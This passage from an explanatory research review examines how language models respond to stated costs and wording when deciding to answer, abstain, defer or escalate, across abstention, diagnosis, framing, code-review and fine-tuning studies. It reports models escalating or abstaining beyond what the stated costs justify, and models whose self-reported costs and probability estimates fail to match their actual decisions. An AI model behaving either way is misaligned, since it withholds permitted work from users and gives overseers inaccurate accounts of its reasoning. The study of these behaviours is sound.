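Wang and colleagues then told the models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer, but abstention hardly changed. The models' stated confidence and accuracy also hardly changed with the penalty, so an unnoticed drop in confidence can't explain the results. The simplest explanation is that the penalty had little influence on whether the models answered, at least with these prompts and questions.

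### An instruction to abstain outweighs the threshold

Moon used the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues on much smaller models whose weights and training stages are public. The main set has 12 versions, which are OLMo 3 7B Instruct, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, each at three stages of training after pretraining. To compare prompts, Moon asked 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

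As described earlier, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%, while changing the threshold had almost no effect. The figures for individual models help explain why. Each entry is the percentage of questions on which the model abstained.

| Model | Without the line, t = 0.5 | Without the line, t = 0.9 | With the line, t = 0.5 | With the line, t = 0.9 |
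|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 8 | 3 | 82 | 78 |
| OLMo 2 7B, final | 5 | 5 | 95 | 94 |
| SmolLM3 3B, final | 12 | 8 | 92 | 94 |
| Mean of the 12 versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 29 | 50 | 50 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 23 | 24 | 39 | 39 |

A model that already abstains on 93% of questions can't abstain much more, but that limit doesn't explain all of the results. With the line in place, the last four models in the table could have abstained much more often, yet their abstention rose by at most 3.4 percentage points. Without the line, the 12 versions could have increased their abstention even more, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered their average abstention by 5.5 points.

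That fall is stronger evidence against rule-following than a flat rate would be. A model that follows the rule can have a flat rate if none of its probabilities lie between the two thresholds, but its rate can fall only if its beliefs change with the threshold. Moon also found reversals on individual questions, which are further evidence against rule-following. They occurred on 1.4% to 40.1% of questions, depending on the version, with an average of 13.5%.

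The models vary widely around this average. Moon's main grader, a language model, counts a reply as an abstention if its content amounts to one, even if the first sentence doesn't declare it. If we count only replies whose first sentence declares an abstention, the three OLMo 3 versions reverse their decisions on 32% to 54% of questions and the other nine models on at most 2.3%. Moon's design also can't rule out that the stated threshold changed the models' confidence in their answers.

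With the abstention line in place, such reversals were rare. The behaviour would then fit a model that follows the rule and assigns nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. The final OLMo 3 version would have to do this for 483 of the 500 questions. When forced to answer them, it was right 32% of the time, so low probabilities would have been reasonable for many of them. Across the 12 versions, however, Moon could use a recalibrated measure of confidence to select 46% of the questions at the 50% threshold, and the models answered 71% of these correctly. If the models were following the rule, their probabilities were far too low.

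Other changes of wording also had large effects. With the threshold fixed at 75%, the abstention rate was 24% when the rule was stated as a points penalty, and 35% and 10% for two paraphrases. It was 55% when the prompt permitted abstention but gave no threshold. A request for brevity produced a rate of 9%, so the effect of the abstention line can't be explained by a limit on the length of the reply.

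Moon cites similar results from other groups. In 2025, Mohamadi and colleagues, studying a training method called reinforced hesitation, found that penalties in the prompt only partly changed abstention. In 2026, Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty, and Ling and colleagues found that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions inflated abstention.

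Moon reports that *I-CALM* (2026) found selective answering far more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for an error. This seems to conflict with Moon's own results, because the threshold t in these prompts is the reward for abstaining, and raising it had little effect. Moon suggests that both results make sense if models respond to whether there is a reward for abstaining but respond little to its size. Such a model would fail any test that varies the cost ratio, but it could look suitably cautious on a single prompt with a generous reward.

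### Giving the model its probability

A model could ignore the threshold because it has no usable estimate of its own accuracy. Moon's probe states the probability, so the model doesn't need such an estimate, yet the 12 versions averaged only 0.037 out of a maximum of 1.

Moon also estimated how high the stated probability of being correct must be before each version switches from withholding the answer to giving it. This switching point should rise by 40 percentage points when the threshold goes from 50% to 90%. It rose by only 7 to 31 points in the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 versions. In the Tulu 3 versions it fell and stayed below 20%, the lowest probability in the probe, so they tended to give even answers that the prompt described as probably wrong. The OLMo 2 versions barely responded to the stated probability, so they had no meaningful switching point.

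Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to the probability they were given, so their low scores don't necessarily mean they failed to apply the threshold. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the given probability, so failure to apply the threshold is a more plausible explanation for its results.

Moon also posed the same choice without a trivia question, giving the models only a probability and a scoring rule. The average score rose to 0.182. The Tulu 3 versions scored 0.30 to 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when the prompt contained a question and their own answer to it. They could compare a probability with a threshold to some extent, but largely stopped doing so when the prompt included a concrete answer.

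Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better with the question present, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though on only 20 questions each. But in the main experiment, where both models had to judge their own answers without a stated probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points.

### Inferring costs from choices

Another way to test a model is to work backwards from its decisions to the costs that would justify them. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, applied the method to four kinds of medical diagnosis: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They tested GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

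They first asked the model for the probability that a patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, they described the same patient and asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. If the model answered that it couldn't decide, they counted this as deferring, the medical equivalent of abstaining.

Suppose a model declares patients healthy when it puts the chance of illness below 7.5%, diagnoses illness above 70%, and defers in between. At 70%, diagnosing illness has a 30% chance of being a false alarm. If the model is indifferent between diagnosing and deferring at that point, deferring must cost 0.3 times as much as a false alarm. At 7.5%, declaring the patient healthy has a 7.5% chance of missing an illness. For this to cost the same as deferring, a missed illness must cost 0.3/0.075, or four, times as much as a false alarm.

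Real choices don't switch so neatly, so the researchers used a statistical model in which the probability of an action falls as its expected cost rises:

Pr(action) = exp(−expected cost of the action) / sum of exp(−expected cost) over all three actions.

They then found the costs that made the observed choices most likely. The method recovers only the ratios between costs, because multiplying all the costs and the amount of randomness by the same number leaves the choices unchanged. Its estimates were fairly insensitive to errors in the stated probabilities. Adding noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% changed the baseline ratios by 1% to 2.5%.

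When the prompt mentioned no costs, some models deferred almost every time, which implies that they treated deferring as having almost no cost. Adding a probability to the prompt made them more decisive, even when it was the model's own estimate from the earlier conversation. If the model had already been using that estimate, repeating it should have made no difference.

Next, the researchers told the models what a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral would cost, and inferred the ratios again. They measured progress in doublings. Suppose a model's original choices imply that a missed illness costs twice as much as a false alarm, and the prompt sets the ratio at eight. Going from two to eight takes two doublings, so if the model's new choices imply a ratio of four, it has moved halfway. If they imply equal costs, it has moved in the wrong direction.

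The inferred cost ratios usually moved towards the stated ones, but some stopped short and others overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning. DeepSeek R1 had the largest share of wrong moves, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. Wrong moves were more common in the cost ratio of missed illnesses to false alarms than in that of deferrals to false alarms. The method may explain some of this difference, since a model that defers almost every time makes few diagnoses from which to infer how it weighs missed illnesses against false alarms.

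Stating the costs helped in many cases. Losses tended to fall most in the settings where switching completely to the stated costs would have reduced them most (correlation 0.56). This result is better than the flat lines Wang and colleagues found, and it comes from prompts that gave every cost as a number and named each possible error.

The models were poor at describing their own costs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues prompted each model to state the costs it would use, then calculated how often its decisions matched the best action under those costs. They repeated the calculation with the costs they had inferred from its choices.

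| Model | Decisions that match its self-reported costs | Decisions that match the inferred costs | Decisions that match inferred costs when the prompt includes its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The costs that GPT-5 reported at minimal reasoning matched its decisions less often than picking one of the three possible actions at random, which would match a third of the time. All the models tended to exaggerate how much more weight they gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm. The inferred costs have an unfair advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. Even so, asking Llama 4 Scout about costs for a specific patient raised the match for its self-reported costs to 60.4%,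 almost as high as for the inferred ones.

The last column suggests that these models can apply a nearly consistent threshold when they are given a probability. When the prompt gave the costs instead, only 73.7% to 77.4% of decisions were consistent with the costs that the researchers inferred from those same decisions. So even if we assume each model used its own costs instead of the stated ones, about a quarter of its decisions remain unexplained.

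Stating the costs also changed some models' probability estimates for the patient. When the researchers repeated the probability question without costs, Llama 4 Scout's answers typically differed by about 10 percentage points. When they added different costs to the question, the typical difference was 22 points. For DeepSeek R1 it rose from 9 to 16, and for GPT-5 at high reasoning only from 9 to 11. Part of the first two models' response to costs may therefore come from changes in their probability estimates, although the rule calls for changing the threshold instead.

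### Where models do become more cautious

The best evidence that a model can follow a stated threshold comes from Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first measured when the model abstained with no stated threshold, and found that it became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below about 39%. By the threshold formula, this corresponds to a cost ratio of about 1.6, so Gemma by default treated a wrong answer as only somewhat worse than no answer.

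When the prompt stated a threshold, Gemma abstained more as the threshold rose and less as its confidence rose. But it gave its confidence about two-thirds of the weight it should have. If the threshold rises by 10 percentage points, Gemma needs about 15 points more confidence to be as likely to answer as before. This makes it too cautious, which is the opposite of what Wang and colleagues saw. Moon reports from the same research that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of items at a threshold of only 10%. Other large models also abstained more as the threshold rose, but they didn't follow it exactly either.

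Splitting the task into separate steps may also help, as it did for the leading models that Wu and colleagues tested. Moon reports that these models also refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though they fell short of the best policy. The benefit of separate steps is consistent with Moon's higher scores on the probe without a question, and with the consistent decisions GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 made once they had a probability to work from. The extra instruction that Wang and colleagues tried is a weaker intervention because it tells the model to use its confidence but doesn't make the comparison a separate task.

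Model size seems a more likely explanation for the conflicting results than the difference in notation. Kalai and colleagues reported similar scores in a small trial that stated penalties instead of rewards. Moon tested the final versions of the four small models with the same wording of the rule, on questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set related to the one Kalai and colleagues used. None of the small models abstained detectably more at a 90% threshold than at 75%, whereas the four frontier models did. In three model families where Moon tested two sizes, the larger model also responded more to the threshold in the probe.

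Larger models don't necessarily respond to the stated costs, though. OLMo 2 32B scored well above a policy of always abstaining at the 75% threshold, which is the only stage of Moon's comparison where it might appear to succeed. Its abstention rate was 40%, 36% and 37% at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. It seems to have declined a useful set of questions regardless of the threshold, as a fixed-threshold policy would.

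The results also depend on the choice of questions. GPT-5-mini went against the rule on about three-quarters of HLE questions at high penalties, mostly by answering when its stated confidence was too low. But it declined 63% of SimpleQA questions even when the prompt mentioned no penalty for errors. Models may say "I don't know" more readily when a question asks for an obscure fact than when it asks for a calculation or an argument.

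All these results come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The larger ones generally responded more to changes in the stated costs, so newer models may do better. The flat abstention rates of GPT-5-nano or OLMo 3 are a poor guide to their behavior.

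## Do models decide alike when the same problem is worded differently?

In Moon's experiments, one line about how to abstain changed the models' behaviour far more than the stated threshold did. Wording also changes people's decisions. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first.

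In both versions, the certain option leaves 200 people alive and the gamble saves 200 on average. Either choice is reasonable, depending on one's attitude to risk, but the wording shouldn't affect the choice. Because the two shares differ by 50 percentage points, at least about half of the students would presumably have chosen differently if they had read the other version.

Even in this famous example, the two versions may not be equivalent. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The certain option would then be better in the first version than in the second. Researchers testing for framing effects therefore have to establish that both versions describe the same problem. With language models, they also have to show that decisions differ more between the versions than between repeated runs of the same prompt.

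### Gains, losses and "uncertain"

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested seven models on FrameBench-HPS, a set of 240 scenarios about health, finance, education or careers, and legal disputes. Each scenario appears in gain, loss and neutral wordings at four probabilities of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%), which makes 2,880 prompts. In one scenario, someone is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. When the probability of success is 60%, the gain wording gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not, and the neutral wording gives the probability of a positive outcome as 60%.

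The models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Zhang and colleagues counted how often a model's recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings, treating a move from "yes" to "uncertain" the same as a move from "yes" to "no". They examined 6,644 complete groups, each containing one model's valid answers to the three wordings of a scenario at one probability. The recommendation changed in 2,153 groups (32.4%), but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 (0.6%).

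In 1,301 groups, the model was uncertain under the gain wording and said "no" under the loss wording. In another 681, it went from "yes" to "uncertain". These two shifts account for 92% of the changes, so when the answer changed, the loss wording nearly always made it less favourable. If a company sent every "uncertain" case to a human, these shifts would add 681 cases to the human's workload and remove 1,301. A test that counted only reversals between "yes" and "no" would miss both shifts.

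The startup prompt doesn't mention how much the investment could return, so none of the three answers is correct, and FrameBench-HPS can only test whether the advice stays the same. The rate at which the advice changed ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-5 at 33.4%.

The main experiment used one call per prompt, so it can't show how much of the change was random. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the prompts for 32 scenarios in a conversational style and sent each one three times to three of the models. Two answers to the same prompt fell into different categories 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to the gain and loss wordings. The wording clearly had an effect, but its size for a given model is less certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed category in 32.6% of groups in the main experiment but in only 14.1% of the conversational comparisons,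 while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 22.8% to 32.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two remedies. In one, they replaced both wordings with a sentence that gives the chances of success and failure, and the rate at which decisions changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. But this makes the gain and loss prompts identical, so the 6.7% is another measure of random variation. A developer can use this method to protect users from the problem, but it doesn't test whether a model can recognise that two wordings are equivalent.

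The other remedy does test this. Yamin and colleagues kept the two wordings but told the model to calculate both probabilities and ignore whether the prompt described the outcome positively or negatively. The category still changed 22.8% of the time, about three times the rate for identical prompts. The instruction was therefore only a partial remedy, and they tried training instead.

### One vote, two descriptions

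Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a much larger shift. They gave 82 models from 11 families two descriptions of a vote, 20 times each.

In the individual wording, every living human must choose option A or option B. If you choose A, you survive. If you choose B and less than 50% of people choose B, you die. In the group wording, if more than 50% of people choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than 50% choose B, everyone survives. In both versions, everyone's votes will become public, and the model must state which option it would choose if it were a living person. The models chose B in 4.3% of replies to the individual wording and 68.8% of replies to the group wording.

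Wang and Zhang describe the two wordings as logically equivalent. The table shows what each one actually says about the voter's fate.

| Voter's choice and result | Individual wording | Group wording |
|---|---|---|
| A, and most people choose A | Survives | Not stated |
| A, and most people choose B | Survives | Survives |
| A, and the vote is tied | Survives | Not stated |
| B, and most people choose A | Dies | Dies |
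| B, and most people choose B | Not stated | Survives |
| B, and the vote is tied | Not stated | Not stated |

The wordings are not literally equivalent, but they become so under the natural assumption that people survive unless the prompt says they die. The most important fact in the problem is that Option A is safe whatever other people do, which makes it the best choice for anyone who cares only about their own survival. This fact is explicit in the individual wording, but readers of the group wording have to infer it.

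The two problems can also differ even when their outcomes are equal, because the best choice for a voter who cares about others depends on how those others will vote. If most people seem likely to choose B, then choosing B is fairly safe and helps form the majority that saves everyone. If most people seem likely to choose A, choosing B probably means dying without saving anyone. When everyone reads the same text, saying that everyone can survive makes a majority for B more likely. A voter could therefore choose A under one wording and B under the other without contradiction, because the wording is evidence about how others will vote. A loan decision doesn't have this complication, because the wording of the prompt doesn't affect whether the lender approves the application.

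The experiment shows that the description strongly influenced the models' choices, but it doesn't show that those choices were inconsistent. The models may have overlooked that A is always safe. With the group wording, they chose B in 81.1% of replies without visible reasoning and 25.4% of replies with it. Working through the cases may have helped models notice that A is safe, but Wang and Zhang didn't assign reasoning at random, so other differences between the models could also explain the gap.

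Random variation can't explain the overall shift. The three Mistral models chose B in none of their 60 replies to the individual wording and in all 60 replies to the group wording. The three DeepSeek models are the exception, choosing B in 15 of 60 replies to the individual wording and 21 of 60 to the group wording. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

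### When a stated cost moves the probability

Changing the cost of an error can change the best action, but it should not change the model's probability estimate. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this in code review, where a model judges whether a patch, a proposed change to a program, will fail its tests. They used 360 issues from Python projects, each with one patch that passed and one that failed.

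The four reviewer models saw the same patch under two sets of costs. In one prompt, accepting a bad patch cost the same as rejecting a good one, so the model should reject if the probability of failure was at least 50%. In the other, accepting a bad patch cost ten times as much, which lowered the threshold for rejection to 1/11, or about 9.1%. Each prompt gave both the costs and the threshold, and asked for a probability and a decision.

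Across 400 pairs of prompts per model, the average absolute change in the reported probability of failure was 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points. Much of this change was random. Kudum and colleagues compared it with the change between identical prompts in a separate set of 40 cases per model.

| Model | Movement when costs change (points) | Movement between identical prompts (points) | Difference (95% interval) |
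|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.4 | 15.4 | 2.0 (−2.7 to 6.6) |
| Grok-4.3 | 9.0 | 5.2 | 3.8 (1.3 to 6.6) |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 6.8 (4.7 to 9.5) |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 15.4 | 10.5 | 4.9 (2.9 to 6.9) |

The difference could be due to chance for DeepSeek. It is clear for the other three models, but at 4 to 7 points it is much smaller than one would expect from the headline figures.

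Averages that keep the sign of each change are more informative, because random increases and decreases tend to cancel out. Across 160 matched cases per model, the higher cost lowered the reported probability of failure by an average of 6.8 points for DeepSeek, 7.9 for Mistral and 9.6 for GPT-5.5. All three intervals exclude zero, so the costs probably did affect DeepSeek's estimates too. Grok's average barely changed.

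These three models thus rated the same patches as less likely to fail when the cost of failure rose. With a threshold of 9.1%, a lower estimate can turn a rejection into an acceptance. Rejecting both patches for an issue costs 1, because one of them is good. At the higher cost of failure, the models' own decisions cost between 1.37 and 3.74 per issue. Kudum and colleagues then applied the 9.1% threshold in code to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, and the cost per issue fell to between 1.00 and 1.13. This method rejected almost every patch, so it did little to pick out the good ones, but it avoided most of the high-cost mistakes.

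GPT-5.5 had the highest cost of the four models, even though 96.8% of its decisions followed correctly from the probabilities it reported. Without a separate score for shifts in belief, like the one Yamin and colleagues use, GPT-5.5 would have seemed to apply the rule well.

Mistral's answers suggest one way that costs can affect the probability a model reports. When the prompt included an all-clear signal about the patch, Mistral gave exactly 9.1%, the threshold printed in the prompt, as its probability of failure in 37 of 80 cases. It never gave that number for the same cases when the prompt didn't contain it. When the prompt raised the cost to 20 and printed the corresponding threshold of about 4.8%, Mistral reported the new number in 18 of 40 cases, compared with 1 of 40 when the prompt still showed the threshold for a cost of 10.

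Whenever Mistral reported the printed threshold as its probability, it rejected the patch, as the prompt required when the two were equal. It may have copied the number, used it as a starting point for an estimate, or decided to reject the patch and then reported a probability to match. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't separate the effect of the costs from that of the printed threshold, because the two always changed together. DeepSeek reported the printed threshold in only 5 of 120 cases, and Grok and GPT-5.5 never did, so copying can't explain the shift in general. But an experimenter who prints a threshold and asks for a probability in the same prompt should check whether the model has repeated the number.

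### Predicting choices in a new wording

Dong and colleagues measure portability by fitting a regression to a model's choices in some wordings, using it to predict the choices in another wording, and comparing it with a regression fitted to that other wording directly. One of their seven games is the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to give to a stranger. The researchers drew sums between $250 and $2,000 and described them as, for example, a surprise performance bonus or leftover project funds, then recorded how much the model gave away.

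Suppose a model gives away half of a bonus but a third of leftover funds. A regression fitted to its answers about bonuses predicts that it will give away $500 of a $1,000 sum, while one fitted to its answers about leftover funds predicts about $333.

To measure the gap between the regressions, Dong and colleagues sorted the predictions into up to 20 bins and paired each prediction with the model's actual choice. The gap is

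½ Σ |P(a, b) − Q(a, b)|,

where P(a, b) is how often choice a occurs with a prediction in bin b under one regression, Q(a, b) is the same frequency under the other, and the sum covers all pairs of choices and bins.

The gap averaged 0.349 but varied widely between games. It was 0.052 for choices between two lotteries, about 0.2 both for two-player games with two options each and for a number-guessing game, and between 0.46 and 0.53 for the four games about sharing or contributing money. Dong and colleagues point out that these four games raise questions of fairness, cooperation and reciprocity, which may depend more on the story.

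But the measure may produce part of this pattern. A lottery choice has two possible answers, while a gift can be any of hundreds of amounts. When many cases share the same answer, one case that leaves a bin can be offset by another that enters it, but when nearly every case has a different answer, each change of bin adds to the gap in full. If the bins are $40 wide and the two regressions always differ by $10, about a quarter of the predictions land in different bins, so the gap can reach 0.25 even though the predictions are almost the same.

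Simple prediction error avoids this problem, and by that measure the wording mattered much less. When the models answered directly, a regression fitted to other wordings typically had an error only about 3% larger than one fitted to the wording being tested. When the models reasoned first, the error was about 1% larger. The lotteries were still the most stable task, but the games with two options each were now among the least stable.

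The gap of 0.349 includes some random variation, since two regressions fitted to different samples would differ even if wording had no effect. Fitting both regressions to separate samples from one wording would show how large a gap this variation produces, and would be the equivalent of sending identical prompts. Dong and colleagues provide other evidence that wording has an effect. Adding the prompt's wording as an input to a regression raised the share of variation it could explain in new choices by 7.6 percentage points for direct answers and 3.4 points for answers with reasoning.

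Some of the wordings also differ in ways that people might reasonably care about. One version of the ultimatum game is about splitting a discretionary research grant, and another is about splitting an advance for a co-authored book. The sums and rules are the same, but a co-author arguably has a stronger claim to half the advance than a collaborator has to half the grant. If fairness matters to the evaluator, a model that makes different offers in the two versions isn't necessarily making a mistake.

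### A study that found stable behaviour

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, came to a more favourable conclusion. They compared five models with 360 people on three psychological tests, and the models often did better. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose among four decks of cards for 80 rounds and learn from their winnings and losses which decks pay best. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, they see how many of ten boxes are red and how many blue, guess the colour of the box that hides a coin, and bet some of their points. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, they must discover a matching rule that changes without warning.

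Li and colleagues then repeated the tests with GPT-4o on 19 variants of each gambling task and 15 variants of the card-sorting task, running each variant ten times. Some variants rescaled the scores or moved the task to an economic or medical setting. Others changed the randomness of the model's output or gave the model a role, such as a person of a certain age or someone averse to risk. Li and colleagues judged that GPT-4o's decision patterns remained "qualitatively unchanged".

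One likely reason for the difference is that these tasks give feedback. By round 40 of the Iowa task, the prompt lists the results of 39 earlier choices, and these show which decks pay well regardless of the story around them. In FrameBench-HPS and the voting study, the model must decide from a single description.

The two studies also used different measures. Li and colleagues looked at overall patterns, which can stay the same while individual decisions change. If GPT-4o chose a good deck in 60 of 80 rounds under both wordings, its choice could still have changed from good to bad, or the reverse, in up to 40 rounds. Zhang and colleagues compared decisions one by one, so they would have counted every change.

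Whether models give their reasons before or after choosing may also matter. Li and colleagues had the models give their reasons first, whereas FrameBench-HPS asked for the recommendation first and the explanation last, and the voting prompts allowed only a letter. But reasoning first isn't enough to make decisions consistent. GPT-5 can reason before it writes an answer, yet its recommendations still changed in a third of the groups.

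The choice of model is a less convincing explanation. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, and its smaller relative, GPT-4o-mini, had the highest rate of change in FrameBench-HPS.

Stability can also be a fault. A model told to play a risk-averse person should bet less, so if GPT-4o's betting did stay the same in that variant, it did not adjust to the role as it should have. In the standard Cambridge task, GPT-4o generally bet less than half of its points whatever the odds. Betting the maximum of 95% every time gives the highest expected score, because the more common colour is always more likely to win.

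Wording may also matter more when a prompt leaves out part of the problem. The lotteries, which stated every prize and probability, were the most stable of Dong and colleagues' tasks on both measures. FrameBench-HPS leaves out what success and failure are worth, and each voting prompt leaves out some outcomes. But complete information does not always make decisions stable. Moon's prompts gave the full scoring rule, and the abstention line still had a large effect. Adding amounts for success and failure to the FrameBench-HPS scenarios would test the idea directly and give each scenario a best answer.

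## Can fine-tuning teach a cost rule that works in a new domain?

Released models often respond too little to the costs in a prompt and too much to its wording, and training might correct both. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured how eight models escalate by default, tried to improve two of them with better prompts, and then fine-tuned one to calculate expected costs. They trained it on loans, hotel bookings and online comments. The fine-tuned model then made the right choice in every reported test on films, which they had left out of training. But the prompt gives the probability that the model's prediction is right, which makes the test easier.

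The tasks come from four datasets of decisions that people really made.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Size | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotelBookings | Whether a guest will keep or cancel a booking | 119,390 bookings | Yes |
| LendingClub | Whether the lender will approve a loan | 20,000 applications, half of them approved | Yes |
| Wikipedia Toxicity | Whether crowd-workers will label a comment toxic | 159,686 comments | Yes |
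| MovieLens | Which of two films a user will rate higher | 1,000,000 ratings by 6,307 users | No |

Most prompts include a sentence the researchers call the signal. It comes from a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by features such as credit score. For a loan applicant with a score of 712, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with scores above 700. If the model predicts approval, p = 0.91. At R = 4, acting has an expected cost of 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, so the model should act. At R = 20, the expected cost is 1.80, so the model should escalate.

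Each case takes two conversation turns. In the first, the model gives a one-sentence reason and a prediction. In the second, it sees its prediction and decides whether to act on it or escalate. The signal supplies the probability the model should use, which helps the experimenter tell a cautious model from an unsure one.

### Default thresholds from 53% to above 100%

All eight models escalated less as the accuracy in the signal rose, but they differed widely in how much accuracy they required. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to its escalation rates and called the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% the implicit threshold. The last column of the table converts each threshold into the cost ratio that would justify it, 1/(1 − threshold).

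| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

These prompts stated no costs, so no threshold below 100% is wrong in itself. GPT-5-mini acted as if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost eleven times as much. A company that switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano to save money would send far more cases to its staff. Size doesn't predict which model is more cautious, since the larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

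A threshold above 100% means that the fitted escalation rate is still above 50% when accuracy reaches 100%. No cost ratio could justify this, because acting on a prediction that is certain to be right carries no risk of error. However, some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased, so a straight line describes them only roughly.

The researchers also estimated how confident the models were in their own accuracy when the prompt had no signal. For example, if a model escalates 30% of loan applications both without the signal and when the signal gives an accuracy of 85%, they would infer that without the signal it acts as if it is right 85% of the time. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 pairings of a model with a condition, which is a group of cases that share a signal. Average inferred confidence ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral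 8x7B, while the models' actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

GPT-5-mini seems well calibrated on average because its errors in different groups cancel out. Its average inferred belief was 80% and its actual accuracy was 78%, but the inferred belief was 38 percentage points too low in one group of loan applications and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments.

These figures measure belief indirectly, because the models never stated a probability. The method assumes that a model applies the same threshold for acting with and without the signal. If removing the signal also changes that threshold, the method will wrongly count the effect as a change in belief.

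The subject matter may also affect a model's willingness to act. In a fifth dataset, MoralMachine, a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people, and the model predicts which group a person would save. With the signal, Qwen3.5-9B was right in 61.2% of these cases. At its implicit threshold of 56%, it should have escalated fewer than half, but it escalated 68.3%. The other five models tested on MoralMachine escalated between 84% and 98%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju think the models recognise that ethical dilemmas have no objectively correct answer. That may be a sensible reason for caution, but a policy based only on p and R would not change with the subject.

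### Stating the costs and allowing more reasoning

The researchers next tried to bring two models closer to 75%, the correct threshold for R = 4. They stated the cost ratio in some prompts and let the models reason for longer in others. Each score below is the percentage of decisions that were right for R = 4.

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 64.7 |
| Costs stated | 63.9 | 75.8 |
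| More reasoning | 61.9 | 73.2 |
| Both | 78.8 | 87.1 |

They conclude that stating the costs and allowing more reasoning complement each other, and that neither is enough alone. This fits the results for Qwen, which gained 16.8 points from both together but almost nothing from either alone. It fits GPT-5-mini less well, because that model's separate gains of 11.1 and 8.5 points add up to 19.6, close to the 22.4 it gained from both.

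But the prompts without costs gave the models no reason to use a threshold of 75%, so scores on those prompts only show how close each model's default behaviour was to that threshold. The better comparison is between the two rows in which the costs were stated, where more reasoning added 14.9 points for Qwen and 11.3 for GPT-5-mini. This suggests that more reasoning helped both models use the costs.

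Even this comparison covers only one cost ratio. Both models began with thresholds near 55%, so anything that made them more cautious could have improved their scores, whether or not they calculated an expected cost. Adding prompts with R = 2 would have helped distinguish general caution from a calculation of expected cost, since extra caution is a mistake on those prompts.

The wording of the cost may also have lowered the scores slightly. The prompt said that a wrong answer "costs 4× more than escalating". Most people would take this to mean four times as much, but it literally means five times as much, which raises the threshold from 75% to 80%. A model that took it literally would lose marks for escalating cases with accuracies between those two values.

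### Training a model to do the arithmetic

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on target responses that they wrote from a template. Each response subtracts the signal's accuracy from 100% to get the error rate, multiplies the error rate by R, and compares the result with 1, the cost of escalating. For the loan with an accuracy of 91% and R = 20, the error rate is 9% and the expected cost is 1.80, so the target decision is to escalate.

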